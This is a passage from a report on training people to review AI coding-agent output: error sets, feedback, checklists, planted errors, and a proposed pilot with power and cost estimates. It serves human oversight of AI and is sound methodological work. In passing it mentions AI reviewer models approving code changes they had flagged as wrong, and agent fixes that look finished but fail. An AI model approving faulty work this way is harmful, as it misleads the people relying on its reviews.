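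The most useful errors for training reviewers are in work that looks finished. In *Pairing Matters*, 35 per cent of 1,100 failed runs went round in circles or used up their budget, which reviewers can notice without training. Another 33 per cent ended in a wrong or incomplete fix. Errors in finished work tend to be in what it does, not in its form. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that 115 of 126 unsuccessful code changes fitted cleanly into the program but did not fix the fault.

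A team that runs short of real errors can create its own. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, did this with 917 programming students who were using an AI assistant. If the assistant's code passed hidden tests, the software prompted the same model for five faulty versions and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. Typical faults were a loop that started one position too late and a counter that counted everything twice.

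Planted errors differ from natural ones, though. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters to repair a planted bug and 24 to repair a natural one. They solved 90 per cent of planted bugs at the first attempt and 51 per cent of natural ones. The planted bugs were made by altering correct code, while the natural ones often came from a misunderstanding of the task. A test made only of planted bugs would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

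The set also needs correct items, but passing the tests does not prove that an item is correct. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), AI judges rated 26 per cent of 1,854 code changes that had passed their tests as wrong and another 37 per cent as doubtful. A manual check in *EviACT* (2026) found 78 of 100 passing changes correct, 12 wrong and 10 undecidable. If a quarter of the items labelled correct are wrong, a reviewer who rejects only those will appear to have a false alarm rate of 25 per cent. Two people should therefore check each item separately, and the team should drop any item whose correctness they can't settle.

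### What carries over from each method

| Method | What carries over | What must change | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection tests | A sample of the real work | Include the request, the logs and the means to run tests | Visual inspection, mostly weak |
| Practice with answers | Known items, with the answer after each | The answer must show where the proof lies | Visual inspection; one related task with AI text |
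| Feedback on regular work | Re-checking a sample of accepted items | Trace later corrections to the approval | Visual inspection and medicine |
| Feedforward | Warning people where errors are likely | Put the model version on every warning | AI output, with mixed results |
| Reference samples | Examples on each side of the limit | Add the request and a written reason | Visual inspection; indirect for AI output |
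| Checklists and reading guides | A short list or a question that takes work | Begin with the request, not the output | Code review; mixed for AI output |
| Planted test items | Measurement with immediate feedback | Keep the errors out of released work | Airport screening |

Selection tests are the least useful of these methods. Experience is a poor basis for choosing reviewers, because even the very experienced readers in Dratsch's mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also found that expertise did not stop a system's design from shifting people's judgement. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* presents a questionnaire on people's tendency to trust automation too much, but an employer would have to check that its scores predict which reviewers will miss errors in agent output.

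One proposed alternative is to use the error set as a work sample. If reviewers differ as much as the FAA's inspectors did, a test with 25 errors would have a reliability of about 70 per cent, and it would take about 46 errors to reach the 80 per cent that Buser and colleagues recommend before a score affects anyone's job. A manager could use the results to decide who checks the riskiest work, but should not hire or dismiss anyone because of a short test.

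Practice with feedback has better support. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who had to say which text a machine had written were right 65 per cent of the time with immediate feedback, against 55 per cent without it. Some people without feedback were consistently wrong because they kept following a bad rule, which did not happen in the feedback group. This is evidence that people can learn to recognise AI text, but reviewers have to find its mistakes, which is a different task. Students in Pădurean and colleagues' study said the exercise was good practice in reading and debugging code, but the study had no control group and did not test whether they had improved.

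The proposal is to show reviewers of agent output the evidence that settled the matter, such as the failing test, the missing requirement or the line in the log that contradicts the report. A reviewer who never opened the log and is told only "that was wrong" will just learn to be more suspicious.

Giving reviewers feedback on their regular work requires rechecking a random sample of the items they approved, as in the glassworks. Software teams can also use bugs found later, tracing them in the same way as for the error set. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs this way to compare agents with human programmers. Reporting the traced bugs to the person who approved the change is a proposal, and it would reveal only the errors that somebody later noticed.

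Of these methods, researchers have directly tried only feedforward as training for working with AI, and it helped on one of two tasks. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people where an AI tended to be right or wrong. When judging whether blurred photographs contained a traffic light, trained people were right 82.6 per cent of the time and untrained people 77.2 per cent, with about 50 people in each group. On multiple-choice questions answered with help from GPT-3.5, training made no difference (74.4 against 75.0 per cent).

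Stringham and colleagues returned to those questions and measured whether people could predict when the AI would fail. After the lesson, 18 of 20 people made better predictions. But everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. People got much worse on some subjects. Their accuracy on machine-learning questions fell from 50 to 8 per cent, apparently because they applied warnings to questions the warnings did not fit.

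These lessons also go out of date quickly. Using the same maths problems and cut-off, Stringham and colleagues found five failure patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5 and only one for GPT-4o. A map of defect locations on a casting can stay valid until the tool or material changes, but a list of an agent's weak points may be valid only until the next release. The proposal is to put a model version and an expiry date on every warning, and to check a sample of the new model's work before renewing the warning.

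Reference samples help with errors that reviewers notice and then accept. People can differ widely about what counts as an error in agent output. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked the points at which someone should have intervened in an agent's run. One at first flagged 53 of 56 actions, so the researchers explained that such points should be rare and asked for a second attempt. A clear example of an action that did not need intervention might have prevented this. For factual claims, the source serves as the reference sample. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

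For judgements of quality, the proposal is to keep pairs of real outputs, one just acceptable and one just unacceptable, each with a sentence explaining why it passed or failed. The pairs should stay useful longer than most warnings about a particular model, because the customer sets the standard, so it doesn't change when the model does.

The best evidence for checklists comes from code review, where a sentence telling people to look for security flaws produced nearly all the improvement. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on AI output in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would change if a step were different, and some did both. The question about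 assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load, and asking both questions was no better. People thought the what-if question had helped them more, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a guide.

A guide for reviewing agent output could have the reviewer start from the request and list what the output must contain before opening it. The reviewer would then look for each requirement, ask what the agent assumed, and run at least one test that the agent did not write. A requirements list did not help in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt this proposal. But that list came from the agent's own account, and here the reviewer would write it.

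The guide should also let reviewers say they don't know. *SecondChance* (2026) uses six fixed questions to review agents' conversations with customers, such as whether the customer agreed to a change after hearing about it. Reviewers answer "Unsure" if they can't tell from the record. *AIRA* (2026), a checklist for AI-written code, has an "unknown" mark that does not count as safe and, for the most serious items, requires a manual check.

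Planted test items could measure how well people review agent output and give them feedback, as they do for airport screeners. Using them to train these reviewers is still only a proposal, and researchers have so far planted errors mainly to find out how many go unnoticed. Planted items are better suited to maintaining a skill than to teaching it, and using them with agent output requires safeguards that airports don't need.

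### A pilot with 24 reviewers

The following pilot is itself a proposal. It tests one method on 24 reviewers over about six months.

1. Log errors for two or three months. Whenever someone finds an error in agent output that a reviewer had approved, keep the request, the output, the model version and the reviewer's comments. Add older cases from the records.
2. Classify each error as not noticed or wrongly accepted. Comments may show which, and the reviewer may remember if asked within a few days. The distinction matters for AI reviewers too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 163 reviews raised a specific concern about a wrong code change and still passed it, while 106 raised none.
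3. Build a test set of 50 items, half of them wrong. Choose short items that a reviewer can check in about five minutes. Give this test to all 24 people, and ask them to write down anything odd, even in items they accept. If they catch half of the errors, the test will produce 300 misses to classify (24 × 25 × 0.5), far more than most logs.
4. Choose one method. Suppose that reviewers had written nothing about the fault in 210 of the 300 misses. Most of the misses are then search errors, so the team picks the reading guide that begins with the request. If most had been wrongly accepted, practice with answers or pairs of reference samples would be a better choice.
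5. Pair reviewers with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which of each pair joins the trained group. The other joins the control group.
6. Train 12 people for four hours, with a 40-minute lesson and 40 practice items. The control group spends the same four hours on the same items, working in its usual way. Neither group gets the answers yet, because feedback is a different method. Ask the trained group not to share the guide until the pilot ends.
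7. When the next model comes out, test everyone on 50 items of its work, with natural errors. Ten of the 25 errors should be of kinds that the training left out.
8. Two or three months later, test everyone on 50 more items from the same release. Using the same release means that a fall in the trained group's lead probably reflects forgetting, not a change in the agent.
9. Give everyone the answers. If the guide worked, teach it to the control group.

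If the trained group has no lead in step 7, the guide may have failed completely or only on the newer model's work. The scores from the last practice session, which used the older model's work, will suggest which.

### What 300 judgements per group can show

Each test gives 300 judgements of wrong items per group (12 × 25). A baseline detection rate of 50 per cent is realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and disputed 10 per cent of the sound ratings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law-school admission questions corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers with the most helpful display.

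Judgements by the same reviewer are related, so the pilot's 300 judgements are equivalent to fewer independent ones. If the share of variation between reviewers is 0.08, as it was between inspectors in the FAA trial, they are equivalent to about 103 (300 divided by 1 + 24 × 0.08, or 2.92). The pilot would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 69 per cent, whereas 300 independent judgements would give the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 61 per cent. Comparing each reviewer's change since the baseline test removes steady differences between reviewers and lowers the 69 per cent to about 65.

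| Analysis | Smallest gain the pilot can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 300 separate judgements per group (misleading) | 11 points |
| Allowing for differences between reviewers | 19 points |
| Also comparing each person with their own baseline | 15 points |
| The same, with 48 reviewers | 11 points |

The pilot can therefore confirm a large gain, like the 20 points that aircraft technicians gained from a fixed route and extra time. It would probably miss a gain of about 5 points, like the one on the traffic-light photographs. If the trained group improves by 10 points more than the control group, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 21 points. A team with this result should repeat the pilot with more people before deciding whether the method works.

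Judgements can also cluster by item. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code reviewers on 24 judgements of planted defects. One arrangement found 22 and another found 14, a difference that looked significant (p = 0.017). But the 24 judgements covered only eight cases, and the difference was no longer significant after a correction for this clustering (p = 0.0625). If all 24 people judge the same 25 errors, a few unusual items can also decide the result. Drawing each person's test from a larger pool reduces this risk but takes more work to prepare.

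The hours depend mostly on how long each item takes. Participants in the study of web agents needed almost four minutes per answer. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert spent about five minutes on each pair of sound and faulty programs, though that expert already knew which was which. At five minutes per item, the pilot costs about 600 hours:

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
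|---|---|---|
| Three tests | 24 people × 150 items × 5 minutes | 300 |
| Training and control sessions | 24 people × 4 hours | 96 |
| Final session with answers | 24 people × 1 hour | 24 |
| Preparing 190 items and 10 spares | 200 × 30 minutes | 100 |
| Finding 50 natural errors, if 10 per cent of outputs are wrong | 500 outputs × 10 minutes | 83 |
| Total | | 603 |

That is about 25 hours per reviewer. If each item took 15 minutes, the tests alone would take 900 hours, so the items need to be short.

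Suppose all 24 people later use the guide and each checks 20 outputs a week, 10 per cent of which contain errors. Raising the detection rate by 15 percentage points would catch about seven more errors a week, or about 350 a year. The pilot would recover the hours spent on it if each extra error caught saved an hour and three-quarters of later work, not counting time spent on any extra false alarms. This also assumes that the gain lasts a year, so the delayed test in step 8 is worth its 100 hours.

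### How the pilot can fail

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers learn the planted errors | They do well on written errors and no better on natural ones | Score the method on natural errors only, and replace the written ones |
| Reviewers reject more of everything | False alarms rise with detection, and d′ stays the same | Add more correct items to the practice, with answers |
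| Reviewers slow down | Minutes per item rise with detection | Repeat the test with the same time limit for both groups |
| Reviewers check only the listed items | They miss more errors of the kinds left out of training | Ask for a free reading of the whole item before the guide |

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), the three AI reviewer models that found the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. The test had 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes to scientific code, and 47 of the defects reached the reviewers. The eight models tested detected 31 to 46 of those 47 defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 sound changes.

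Suppose the trained group's detection rate in the pilot rises from 50 to 65 per cent while its false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 18 per cent. Its d′ is then 1.30, compared with 1.28 before, so the reviewers have become readier to reject items but hardly better at telling faulty ones from correct ones. With 300 correct items per group, the pilot would reliably detect a rise in false alarms only if the rate reached about 25 per cent. The team should therefore calculate d′ for each group, and not treat a non-significant rise in false alarms as evidence that the rate is unchanged.

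Extra time can also make training look more effective than it is. Under the simple model of random search, a reviewer who finds 50 per cent of errors in five minutes will find 62 per cent in seven. Most of a 15-point gain could therefore come from two more minutes per item, which a manager could allow without any training.

Narrowed attention is the hardest failure to detect. If each reviewer sees ten errors of kinds left out of training, the pilot would reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more between the groups. Comments from AI reviewers could narrow attention as a list can. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which such comments redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. If the team already uses automated review, it should be on for both groups or off for both.

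### Consent and removing planted errors

Before the baseline test, the organiser should tell reviewers what the pilot measures, who will see individual scores and how long the team will keep them. Taking part should be voluntary. Scores should not count towards pay or appraisals, because that would give people a reason to reject anything doubtful or to compare notes. Items from the log should not include the name of the person who missed the error or any customer's private data.

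Reviewers also need to know that some items contain deliberate errors, though not which ones. Pădurean and colleagues warned their students that the assistant was likely to make mistakes, but the software did not show which bugs it had planted. The researchers recommend studying how openness about this affects trust. A warning makes people more careful, so both groups in a pilot should get the same one.

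Planting errors in regular work after the pilot carries a further risk, because a planted bug is real code that could reach a customer, whereas an airport's planted weapon exists only on the screen. If a team plants 40 errors a month and removes each one with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one gets through in a month is 33 per cent. Over a year it is about 99 per cent, so careful removal by hand is not good enough.

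The safer proposal is to plant errors only in copies of the team's finished work, stored where nobody can release them and no other agent can build on them. A register hidden from reviewers lists each copy. As soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, the software reveals the error and deletes the copy. Any corrected version it shows the reviewer must also stay out of the product. Reviewers may recognise old work, which makes the test easier, so the copies should come from projects they did not review.
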